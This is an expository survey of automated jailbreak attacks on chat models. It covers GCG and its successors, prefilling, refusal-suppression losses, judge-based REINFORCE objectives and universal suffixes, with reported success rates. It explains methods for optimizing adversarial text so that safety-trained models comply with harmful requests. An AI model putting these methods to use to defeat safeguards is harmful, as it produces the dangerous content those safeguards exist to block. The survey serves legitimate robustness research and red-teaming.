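Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, June 2023) tested whether such searches could make a chat model produce toxic text. They ran ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2, on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to avoid harm, and on Vicuna, a LLaMA model with safety training. Each test began with a harmless conversation. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, and succeeded if the target, one to three tokens of toxic text, appeared anywhere in the reply.

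This was harder than the task Jones and colleagues had designed ARCA for. They could choose every token up to the start of the output, but a chat template inserts a marker between the user's message and the reply. Carlini and colleagues also tried placing the adversarial tokens before the user's question, which put those tokens further from the reply.

| Model | ARCA, after the question | ARCA, before it | GBDA, after the question | GBDA, before it |
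|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 67% | 16% | 12% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

The figures for Vicuna could mean that safety training had made the model robust or that the searches had missed inputs that work. To decide between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues needed problems that they knew had a solution.

They built them by finding the solutions first. They took openings from Wikipedia, placed up to a million token sequences in front of each one (drawn at random when there were too many to try them all), and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. The model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the preceding text contains an open one. They then chose a continuation with a probability of about one in a million as the target. They had already seen a sequence produce it, so they knew that at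 least one solution existed.

Given the same number of tokens as the known solution, ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Both searches left most of the problems unsolved even on GPT-2, the easiest of the three models to attack, so their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was robust. The brute-force search succeeds every time in this test only because Carlini and colleagues picked each target from what it had found, and it would almost never work for a target chosen in advance.

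The test problems had harmless targets and were run only on GPT-2, so they could not show that a harmful input existed for Vicuna. Models that accept images provided some further evidence. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels by ordinary gradient descent, and this produced toxic text in every trial on four such systems. These systems convert an image into vectors that the language model processes like token embeddings. Some vectors therefore make a safety-trained model produce toxic text, but those vectors need not correspond to any tokens. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that a better search over text might also succeed.

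Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the GCG paper, which confirmed the conjecture the following month. Its results also suggest that the earlier attacks had weaknesses besides their search method. Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on a Vicuna model with an affirmative reply to a harmful request as the target, and the model complied with 95 of 100 requests. The earlier attacks had aimed for a toxic phrase in the middle of a harmless conversation, which was probably a much harder target, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

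## The target string as the attacker's objective

GCG's target is usually an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is a soup recipe". The target-string loss is the sum of the target tokens' negative log-probabilities, so it doesn't depend on what comes after the target. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if the model can be brought into a state where this opening is its most likely reply, it will probably go on to answer the request.

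"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" considers using a complete answer as the target and identifies two drawbacks. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may be more likely to give one of the others. A complete answer also fits only one request, while the goal is a suffix that works on many.

A target of "Sure" alone would fit every request, but a suffix can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. Their example is a suffix containing "Nevermind, tell me a joke". The model would gladly agree to that and ignore the original request. With invented probabilities for the soup example, the two targets rank a pair of suffixes in opposite orders:

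| Suffix | p("Sure") | p(rest of target, after "Sure") | Loss on "Sure" alone | Loss on full target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a joke | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 9.32 |
| Keeps to the soup | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.90 |

Repeating the request in the target heavily penalizes the joke suffix, because a model about to tell a joke is very unlikely to begin by introducing a soup recipe. In earlier attacks on models that accept images, targeting the first token was often enough, but an attacker has much more freedom with pixels than with text. People writing jailbreaks by hand had also told models to begin with "sure", which Zou and colleagues describe as only marginally successful.

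The case for an affirmative target rests on three premises:

1. A low loss makes the model begin its reply with the target.
2. A model that begins this way goes on to comply.
3. What it then writes is a real answer.

### Does a low loss produce the opening?

As with ARCA's outputs, a target probability above one half (a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69) guarantees that greedy decoding produces the target. When the loss is higher, the outcome depends on how it is spread over the tokens. For example, with a ten-token target, suffix A might give the first token a probability of 0.01 and the other nine 0.95 each, for a total loss of 5.07, while suffix B gives all ten a probability of 0.6, for a total of 5.11. The search ranks A higher because its loss is lower, but under greedy decoding B produces the entire target and A almost certainly leads to a refusal. A's nine likely tokens don't help because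 the loss computes each token's probability as if the model had already written the target tokens before it.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, attribute this problem to averaging the loss over tokens, but a sum would hide a bad first token just as well, since dividing by a fixed number of tokens doesn't change how the suffixes rank. They ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured the success rate of each. The most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either over the whole run or among those from the last step. The loss is therefore an imperfect guide to success, but comparing total loss with success can't show that the first token is the cause. Their remedy gives the early target tokens more weight in the loss.

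Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*. They tracked the losses of the first, second, fourth and eighth target tokens separately during a GCG run, and concluded that the first token is the main difficulty and that the others add noise to the search for it. Their method, DeGCG, first searches for a suffix that makes only the first token likely, then continues from that suffix with the full target. The first stage alone could produce something like the joke suffix, so the second is needed to bring the reply back to the request. A variant alternates between the two stages.

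The tests of DeGCG used HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge model, and gave every method 500 steps in total. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, the success rate rose from 21.7% to 43.9% on the requests used in the search and from 19.5% to 39.0% on new ones. The paper's abstract gives these figures for the alternating variant, but its results table lists them under plain DeGCG. The gains were smaller on models that were easier to attack. On new requests, success rose from 69.4% to 81.1% on OpenChat-3.5 and from 81.2% to 86.2% on Starling-LM, and it stayed at about 84% on Mistral-Instruct.

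### Is the wording natural for the model?

The search is also harder if the model would rarely phrase its reply like the target. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) found in *Sockpuppetting* that none of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B naturally begins a reply with "Sure", even when the request is innocuous. An attacker whose target starts with that word has to overcome the model's usual style as well as its safety training.

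One of their experiments shows how much the target's wording can matter. They placed the optimized string at the start of the model's reply instead of in the user's message, and changed the target's wording because the search did not work well with the standard one. Together, these changes raised the success rate on new requests by as much as 64 percentage points over their GCG baseline on Llama-3.1-8B. A comparable search in the user's message, using the same new wording, matched or nearly matched these results on Llama and Gemma and fell clearly short only on Qwen. The new wording therefore accounted for much of the gain that had seemed to come from the string's position.

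Attackers can fit the target to the model automatically. AdvPrefix (Zhu et al., 2024) looks for openings that the model is already fairly likely to write and that usually lead to compliance. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah et al., 2025) suppresses the model's refusals by editing its internal activations, then uses its reply as the target.

### Does the model carry on?

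Anyone running an open-weight model can test the second premise without a suffix by prefilling, which means writing the opening into the reply and letting the model continue. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried this on three models with 100 AdvBench requests, using another model to judge the replies. Without prefilling, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. With the standard opening, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 75% and Qwen3-8B with 61%. A small formatting change raised Qwen's figure to 98%. Gemma-7B complied with at most 21% under any single opening they tried.

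For Llama and Qwen, then, the premise mostly holds. In the same study, GCG suffixes optimized for individual requests did little better on Llama than asking directly. Since Llama usually complied once the opening was there, the search must mostly have failed to produce it. The study's version of GCG stopped early when it made no progress, which may have lowered its score somewhat.

Gemma often wrote something close to the target and then went back to refusing, sometimes in the next sentence. A low loss is a much weaker sign of success on a model that does this. With the optimized string at the start of the reply, one search reached a loss of 1.45 on Llama and succeeded on 3 of 100 requests, while a longer search reached 0.55 and succeeded on 71. On Gemma, both searches reached a loss between 0.50 and 0.55, but their success rates were less than half of that 71%.

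Prefilling may work so well because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). If training has made refusal likely at the start of a reply but has barely changed what follows an affirmative start, an attacker who gets past the first few tokens meets little further resistance. The results for Llama and Qwen fit this account, but those for Gemma show that it doesn't apply equally to every model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that Qi and colleagues, among others, have trained models to return to refusal after an affirmative start, which made them much more robust to prefilling.

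The opening may not always cause the model to comply. Suffixes sometimes succeed even when the model never writes the exact target, and some appear to work like hand-written jailbreaks, for instance by getting the model to answer in another language. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis therefore consider a second interpretation, in which the target's probability is only a proxy for how likely the model is to comply in general. They suspect each interpretation is sometimes right.

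### Penalizing refusals

If a model can begin affirmatively and still refuse, the attacker can add a term to the loss that makes refusals less likely. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are an easier thing to specify than harmful answers, because models refuse in a small number of stock phrases. Their attack, DSN, adds a penalty for these phrases anywhere in the reply, up to a maximum length:

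loss = target-string loss + α × refusal loss

For the refusal loss, DSN uses −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of a refusal token. This loss falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.001, so reducing p further barely lowers it. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would instead give ln p, which has no lower limit. Reducing p from 0.001 to 0.000001 would then lower the loss by another 6.9, and that gain could outweigh the target loss even though the probability of refusal was already negligible.

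Huang and colleagues penalize refusal inside the model. They build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a particular direction in a chat model's activations largely determines whether it refuses. The direction, r, runs from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones. The loss of their attack, IRIS, is

loss = (1 − β) × target-string loss + β × Σ (r · h)²

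where h runs over the activations at the last input token in every layer, and β sets the balance. The second term is small when the activations contain little of the refusal direction. Since it acts before the model has written anything, it doesn't depend on a list of phrases.

On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-3, a 2024 model, ordinary GCG succeeded on only 2% and IRIS on 58%. Most of the increase seems to come from the refusal term, because IRIS reached 50% with equal weights and the standard opening. A larger β and the use of the model's own replies as targets added the rest. Huang and colleagues got the idea for IRIS after noticing that some suffixes optimized for one request worked on many others, as if they switched off refusal in general.

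*TAO-Attack* aims its penalty at the place where Gemma turned back. The first stage of its loss is

loss = −ln p(target | input) + α ln p(refusal | input, target)

The second term decreases as the model becomes less likely to refuse directly after the target. To obtain realistic refusals, the attack first collects some of the model's own replies to the request with random suffixes attached, then lowers their probability one at a time. The term uses the plain logarithm that DSN avoids, but its weight is only 0.2.

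The reported gain from the refusal penalty is large, but the penalty may not account for all of it. A version with a new rule for ranking swaps succeeded on 65% of requests and took 620 steps on average. With the refusal penalty added, success rose to 100% and the average fell to 261 steps, which match the figures given elsewhere for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same comparison also removed a target template in which the model describes its own output as harmful. That template may itself provoke refusals, so some of the improvement could come from removing it.

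### Is the answer real?

A reply can contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues give examples in which the model keeps repeating the target, or announces the material and then changes the subject. In the soup example, the model might write "Sure, here is a soup recipe" and then ask whether the user needs anything else. *TAO-Attack* describes replies containing a program that has a dangerous-sounding name but does something safe. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count all of these as successes.

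The second stage of TAO-Attack's loss addresses this by penalizing whatever the model currently writes after the target, while still rewarding the target itself. This stage begins once the model's reply starts with the target, and the attack returns to the first stage if refusals appear in three consecutive steps. The penalty moves the search away from one useless continuation but doesn't indicate a better one, so the next may be just as useless.

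In the same test, the second stage left the success rate at 100% and reduced the average number of steps from 261 to 243. A second-stage step took 7.1 seconds, compared with 6.1 for the first stage. At those speeds, the second stage saves time only if it makes up less than about 45% of the steps. Because the success rate was already 100%, the test can't show whether the second stage makes answers more useful.

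### Scoring the model's own replies

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a case in which GCG did almost exactly what its loss asks for. The suffix gave the target a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, and the model then completed the reply harmlessly. A better search could not have fixed this, since the objective was nearly met. They replaced the target-string loss with an objective based on complete replies:

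expected reward = Σ p(reply | input) × reward(reply)

The sum covers every possible reply, and a judge model rates the harmfulness of each from 0 to 1. If the ratings are accurate probabilities, the expected reward is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply.

Summing over all possible replies is infeasible, so the attack estimates the objective from a few of them using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each reply gets a weight equal to its own reward minus the average reward of the others. For example, three replies with rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 get weights of 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The loss is the weighted sum of the replies' negative log-probabilities, so lowering it makes the first, harmful reply more likely and the other two less likely. When all the replies are harmless, the weights would be close to zero, so the attack adds a small constant that pushes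 the search away from all of them.

Like GCG, REINFORCE-GCG shortlists swaps by gradient and then checks them exactly, but it uses the new loss for both. Each step uses up to four replies: the usual affirmative target extended by the model, the model's greedy reply, one random sample, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. Ordinary GCG is the special case in which the only reply is the target and its reward is always 1.

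Geisler and colleagues compared the two losses on 200 HarmBench requests, with 500 steps each, on models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

They also tried targets from AdvPrefix on Llama 3 8B and on a version protected by circuit breakers, a defense that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful output:

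| Loss and target | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, standard target | 35% | 2% |
| GCG, AdvPrefix target | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE-GCG, standard target | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE-GCG, AdvPrefix target | 81% | 48% |

On the unprotected model, better wording alone achieved nearly as much as the new loss. On the protected model, each change alone succeeded on less than a quarter of the requests, and the two together succeeded on almost half. The paper's abstract gives a 50% success rate against circuit breakers, but that figure covers only requests for which an attack on the unprotected model had already succeeded, and the search started from the replies that attack produced.

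The success rate depends heavily on which replies are added to the standard target. On Llama 3 8B, adding a random sample did not help. Adding the most likely harmful reply found so far raised the success rate to 56%, and adding the greedy reply as well raised it to 73%. In one run, the target's loss fell at first, then rose once the greedy reply had become harmful. The target had helped the search get started, and the model then complied with different wording.

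The new REINFORCE loss also mattered more for choosing among the tested swaps than for shortlisting them. Swaps proposed at random and then selected with this loss did much better than ordinary GCG. Geisler and colleagues suspect that testing 512 candidates per step provides enough variety for even a poorly matched gradient to be enough.

REINFORCE-GCG needs much more computation per step than plain GCG, averaging 9.4 times as much in one experiment. In a separate test on Llama 3, a plain GCG step took 1.3 seconds, while a REINFORCE-GCG step took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, depending on the length and harmfulness of the replies. Most of the extra time goes into checking the candidates, because the loss may cover up to 128 tokens of each reply instead of a target of about 26. Even so, REINFORCE-GCG had the higher success rate for most running times on Llama 3 8B, where plain GCG was allowed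 5,000 steps. By comparison, finding an AdvPrefix target took about five minutes per request on two high-end graphics processors.

An attack that optimizes a judge's score may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. REINFORCE-GCG used the same HarmBench judge for the search and the final evaluation, so its success rates can't show whether this happened. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in randomly chosen replies, although the model with circuit breakers often began to stutter late in its output. They used two judges when they combined the new loss with projected gradient descent, a continuous relaxation method. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the attack success rate was 96% under the judge used in the search and 70% under the other judge, which was given replies of the same length.

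## The greedy search step and its 2023 results

GCG searches for a suffix that lowers the attacker's chosen loss. The search is based on greedy coordinate descent, which changes one variable at a time and always makes the change that reduces the loss most. Here the variables are the suffix positions, and each can hold any token in the vocabulary. GCG approximates greedy coordinate descent by testing a random sample of the token swaps shortlisted using the token gradient.

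### One step of the search

The attacker supplies a prompt with a starting suffix, the positions that the search may change, the loss, and three numbers: the shortlist size k, the batch size B and the number of steps T. For the starting suffix, Zou and colleagues show a row of exclamation marks in their example, while Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, used a row of x's. Each step then has five parts:

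1. Compute the token gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative scores, which are the ones predicted to lower the loss most.
3. Make B copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy to get its exact loss.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new current suffix.

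After T steps, the algorithm returns the current suffix.

The fifth part compares the copies only with each other, so if every tested swap raises the loss, the search still makes the one that raises it least, unless a copy drew the token that was already there. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, and the final suffix may be worse than an earlier one. It makes sense to keep a record of the best suffix so far. Some related searches never accept a worse suffix. For example, the version of AutoPrompt in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) ignores any swap that doesn't lower the loss.

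### Counting the work

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and T = 500. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this gives the following counts:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single swaps that exist at each step | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlists | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Swaps tested per step | B | 512 |
| Loss evaluations in a full run | 512 × 500 | 256,000 |

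A 500-step run thus takes 40% as many loss evaluations as trying every possible single-token swap once, and it tests only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. Computing the gradients adds less than 1% to the compute, since each of the 500 gradients takes about as much as three forward passes.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put a GCG attack on two models at 513,000 model evaluations. That matches 512 tested swaps and one gradient computation per step, over 500 steps on each model. By their estimate, GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on computer vision systems, where one to five gradient computations can be enough. They therefore propose limiting attackers in experiments by the number of model evaluations, because a limit on how much of the text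 may change makes little sense for jailbreaks.

The search is only approximately greedy because each step tests about a tenth of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps. It draws 512 at random, but some draws coincide, leaving about 487 different swaps on average. The best shortlisted swap therefore has a 9.5% chance of being tested, and the best swap tested ranks about tenth on average. Testing all 5,120 would always find the best shortlisted swap, but each step would take ten times as many evaluations.

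The shortlist size, k, determines how much the search relies on the gradient. With k = 1, the gradient would determine all 20 possible swaps. The shortlist would include every token if k were 32,000, so the gradient would play no part and the method would become a random search with exact checks. In 2026, Akar kept the original 20 tokens, batch of 512 and shortlist of 256, but ran 250 steps by default.

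### Testing all positions at once

AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests a batch of replacements spread across all positions. Zou and colleagues call this change "seemingly minor" but found it had a surprisingly large effect.

A small example shows how it can help. Take a suffix of three tokens, with four shortlisted replacements for each and enough compute to test four swaps per step. The exact changes in loss are invented:

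| Position | Changes in loss from the four replacements |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0, −0.8, −0.6, +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.0, +0.3, +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.2, +0.4, +0.6, +0.9 |

If AutoPrompt picks a position at random and must make a swap, the loss changes by −1.0, −0.1 or +0.2, depending on the position, for an average of −0.30. Testing four different swaps drawn from all twelve gives an average of −0.63. This wider search sometimes misses the best token at position 1, but it usually finds one of the three good tokens there and rarely chooses a swap at position 3.

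The advantage depends on the positions being unequal. If every position had one token that lowered the loss by 1.0 and three that did nothing, AutoPrompt would find a good token at every step, while four draws from all twelve swaps would miss the good ones about a quarter of the time. Real suffixes seem closer to the first case, in which positions are unequal. Li, Hao and colleagues found that the best swaps usually replace tokens with a positive score of their own, which suggests that swaps at some positions can lower the loss much more than swaps at others.

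The settings of the original comparison may also have favored GCG. Zou and colleagues gave both methods a batch of 512 and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. If those settings were applied as stated, AutoPrompt could test at most 256 different swaps per step, because it considered only one position, while GCG tested nearly twice as many. Some of GCG's lead could therefore come from wasted evaluations in AutoPrompt, although testing more tokens would not have helped at positions where no swap was good.

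Zou and colleagues expected that ARCA, which also changes one position at a time, would benefit from searching all positions, but they used the more basic method for simplicity.

### Results on single requests

In the 2023 experiments, Zou and colleagues attacked two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They searched for a separate suffix for each of the first 100 entries in each AdvBench test. Every method could adjust 20 tokens over 500 steps. For PEZ and GBDA, which adjust mixtures of tokens by gradient descent, they optimized 16 sequences at once and kept the best.

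| Model | Method | Exact strings | Mean loss on strings | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 11% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% |

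The paper's text differs from its results table in places. The text gives GCG a 55% success rate at eliciting exact strings from Llama-2, while the table gives 57%. The text also says GCG succeeds on "a vast majority" of individual requests to Llama-2, which overstates a 56% success rate.

GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is much larger on exact strings than on requests. The losses help explain this. If they are averages per target token, as seems likely, AutoPrompt's loss of 0.5 on Vicuna corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.61 per token, and GCG's loss of 0.1 to about 0.90. An exact string needs every token to be right, which is much less likely at 0.61 per token. For a request, other wording also counts, so a moderately good search may be enough on a model that is easy to attack. AutoPrompt failed on only five requests on Vicuna, so a better search could succeed on at most five more.

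With 100 cases per setting, the differences on exact strings are far too large to be due to chance. The difference on requests to Llama-2 is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 46% to 65% for 56 successes out of 100 and about 36% to 55% for 45. Both methods were tested on the same requests, so comparing the results request by request might give a clearer answer. But AdvBench contains many similar requests, and the first 100 are not a random sample, so these intervals may understate the true uncertainty.

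Later tests support the ranking. In *HarmBench* (2024), GCG succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and AutoPrompt on 25%. The gap was similar on the larger Llama-2 models, at 58% against 32% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 68% against 40% for the 70-billion one. On Vicuna-7B it was again small, at 80% against 73%. PEZ and GBDA succeeded on 7.4% and 5.6% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, where direct requests worked 3% of the time. On Vicuna, both succeeded less often than direct requests, which worked 52% of the time.

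The 2023 comparison gave PEZ and GBDA each about a tenth of GCG's compute. Each ran sixteen sequences for 500 steps, which requires 8,000 gradient computations, equivalent to roughly 24,000 forward passes. Extra compute does not explain GCG's lead, because GCG also led when *Claudini* gave every method the same number of arithmetic operations. That test used five models and random ten-token strings as targets. The mean loss was 4.43 for GCG, 9.24 for AutoPrompt, 11.01 for GBDA and 11.21 for PEZ, and GCG had the lowest loss of the four on every model. Because the targets were random, the test measures how well a method lowers the loss, not whether a low loss makes a model comply.

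### Local minima and unfinished searches

GCG can fail on a request for which a working suffix exists. One reason is that it changes a single token at a time. Consider a suffix of two tokens, each of which can be A or B, with these invented losses:

| Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|
| A A | 2.0 |
| B A | 2.5 |
| A B | 2.4 |
| B B | 0.5 |

From "A A", either swap raises the loss, even though making both would lower it to 0.5. A suffix that no single swap can improve is called a local minimum. A search that accepted only improvements would get stuck at "A A". GCG always takes the best tested copy, so it can move to "A B" and then to "B B". But it can also go straight back to "A A", or leave a good suffix and not find it again.

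Some of the AI-written attack methods in *Claudini* deal with this by replacing random tokens once the loss has stopped improving for a set number of steps. The benefit is uncertain. On the random strings, the best version with these replacements reached a loss of 0.37 on one model, while the best version without them reached 0.12. Both versions used a continuous relaxation, so the result may not carry over to GCG.

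A search can also fail because it ends too early or draws an unlucky sequence of swaps. Zou and colleagues found that GCG's loss on exact strings fell quickly at first and then gradually over the remaining steps. Akar compared 250 and 500 steps on 22 harmful requests, using GCG's search to match a chosen pattern of internal activations instead of a target string. The longer search raised the number of successes from 6 to 7 on Gemma-2-2B and from 9 to 12 on Qwen3-1.7B.

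GCG has succeeded much less often with a smaller search budget. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran it for 100 steps with a shortlist of 64 and a batch of 64, for a total of 6,400 loss evaluations, or 2.5% of the original number. By their human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of 520 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 56% of 100 requests in the original experiment. A stricter standard of success explains little of this gap, because counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success raised the rate only to 6.7%. The two experiments may have differed in other ways too, but a low success rate from such a short search is weak evidence that a model is robust.

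Because the batches are random, two runs with the same settings can end with different suffixes. Akar used five random seeds to repeat an experiment that aimed to make a model answer in German, and the success rate varied noticeably. In a related test on 30 prompts, running the model at higher numerical precision raised the rate from 53% to 70%, but Akar considered even that difference within the variation between seeds. The starting suffix mattered less. Starting with a plain instruction to answer in German instead of a row of x's left the rate unchanged on two models and lowered it by 3 and 7 percentage points on two others.

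### Suffixes that change when typed

GCG searches over token IDs, but a chat window accepts only text. As with GBDA, converting the tokens to text and back can change them, in which case the loss was computed on an input that the model never receives.

Algorithm 1 as published does not check whether a suffix keeps the same tokens when it is decoded to text and tokenized again, but implementations usually do, and they discard candidates whose tokens change. nanoGCG, a widely used implementation, does this by default. It also excludes tokens with characters outside the basic ASCII set, such as accented letters. According to Geisler and colleagues, GCG keeps all the candidates if every one in the batch fails the check, so the search continues with a suffix that may be tokenized differently when typed.

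*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing attacks on language models, reports that nanoGCG's version of this check removed 54.7% of 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. Unless the software drew replacements, that rate would leave only about 230 of 512 candidates to test at each step, and the figure of 256,000 loss evaluations would be an upper limit.

Tokens can also merge across the edges of the suffix, so checking the suffix on its own misses some invalid candidates. If the request ends in "so" and the suffix begins with "up", the suffix passes the check by itself, but the tokenizer may join the two into "soup" when it processes the whole message. The same can happen where the suffix meets the markers of the chat template. *AdversariaLLM* therefore tokenizes the entire conversation at once. This raised the share of rejected candidates only slightly, to 56.4%, but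 removed additional candidates in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible to produce by typing.

These corrections, along with fixes to the handling of spaces and end-of-turn markers, increased GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. The fixes were measured together, so the filter's own contribution is unknown. A stricter filter gives the search fewer swaps to choose from, but it can still raise the success rate because it keeps the search from pursuing suffixes that stop working once they are converted to text. Some experiments omit the filter. Wan and colleagues, for example, disabled it for Llama-3, so some of the suffixes their search found may not correspond to text that a user could enter.

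## One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix works on many different requests, including ones not used in the search. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues called universal worked both on new inputs and on other models. Later authors have used the word for either property, which accounts for some of the disagreement about GCG. Here, "universal" means only that a suffix works across requests, and "transfer" means that it works on other models.

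### Adding up the requests

Zou and colleagues extend GCG to several requests in what they call Algorithm 2. It keeps one suffix s and minimizes the total loss over m requests:

total loss = L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + Lₘ(s)

Each request has its own affirmative target. The search step is the same as for a single request, except that it sums the token gradients across requests to shortlist token substitutions, and sums the exact losses to choose among them.

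Before adding the gradients, the algorithm clips each one to unit norm, meaning a length of 1. Otherwise a request with a very steep loss could determine the shortlist by itself. Here is an example with two candidate tokens and invented scores, where negative scores predict a lower loss:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | −8 | −6 |
| Request 2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Sum without clipping | −7.4 | −6.8 |
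| Request 1, clipped | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum with clipping | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Clipping changes the top-ranked swap from A, which should raise the loss on request 2, to B, which should lower the loss on both requests. The algorithm doesn't rescale the exact losses, so a request whose loss changes much more than the others' can still determine which swap is chosen.

The search starts with only the first request and adds the next one each time the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using every request from the start, but they give no figures. It also saves computation, because using all 25 requests throughout would take 6.4 million loss evaluations with the original settings, 25 times as many as a single-request run. However, the search can get stuck on an early group of requests and never reach the later ones. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis instead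 optimized all 25 of their training requests at once, averaging the gradients and losses.

The same sum can include several models if they share a tokenizer, because each entry in the token gradient then refers to the same token in every model. Zou and colleagues could therefore add gradients from two sizes of Vicuna and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. With different tokenizers, the same entry might refer to "soup" in one model and "!" in another, which is why Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, could not combine Llama-2 with Google's Gemma. Methods that optimize embeddings directly can't add gradients across models this way even when the tokenizer is the same, because each model has its own embeddings.

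### Results on new requests

The table sets Zou and colleagues' 2023 results for suffixes shared by 25 AdvBench behaviors beside those for suffixes fitted to single requests:

| Model | Method | Fitted suffixes | Shared suffix, 25 training requests | Shared suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |
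| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The GCG suffixes worked almost as well on new requests as on the training ones. This is less impressive because AdvBench contains many near-copies, with the word "bomb" appearing in 25 of its instructions. But Meade and colleagues trained suffixes on 25 requests from a more varied set of 50 AdvBench requests, and the suffixes also worked on the other 25. On four models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone, without preference alignment, the suffixes did better on the unseen requests than on the training ones. They also worked on requests from other benchmarks, including one about hate speech, which is quite different from most of AdvBench's subjects.

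### Why the shared suffix did better on Llama-2

On Llama-2, the shared GCG suffix succeeded on 88% of its training requests, while suffixes fitted to single requests succeeded on only 56%. A perfect search would do at least as well when fitting a suffix to each request separately, because any request the shared suffix works on has at least one working suffix to find.

Luck probably explains part of the gap, because the 56% comes from 100 separate runs and the 88% from only one. Meade and colleagues repeated the search for a shared suffix three times, with the original settings and a judge that looks for refusal phrases. Their Llama-2 suffixes averaged 50% on training requests and 38% on new ones, with standard deviations of 30 and 20 percentage points. The best reached 85% and 60%. The average shared suffix was therefore no better than the 2023 suffixes that were each fitted to one request.

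However, Huang and colleagues found a similar gap without training any suffix on more than one request. They fitted a suffix to each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, the fitted suffixes succeeded on 34% of their own requests (17), but the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50 (44). The fitted searches had therefore missed working suffixes for at least 27 requests. When they repeated GCG with ten random seeds, the number of requests a suffix worked on varied considerably. Trying many suffixes on each request makes use of this variation, unlike running one fitted search per request. *Breadth Beats Depth* builds on a related idea by selecting among the suffixes from many short runs and continuing from the chosen ones.

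The request used in the search also affects how well a suffix works. Over the ten seeds, suffixes made for the five best source requests did significantly better than those made for the five worst.

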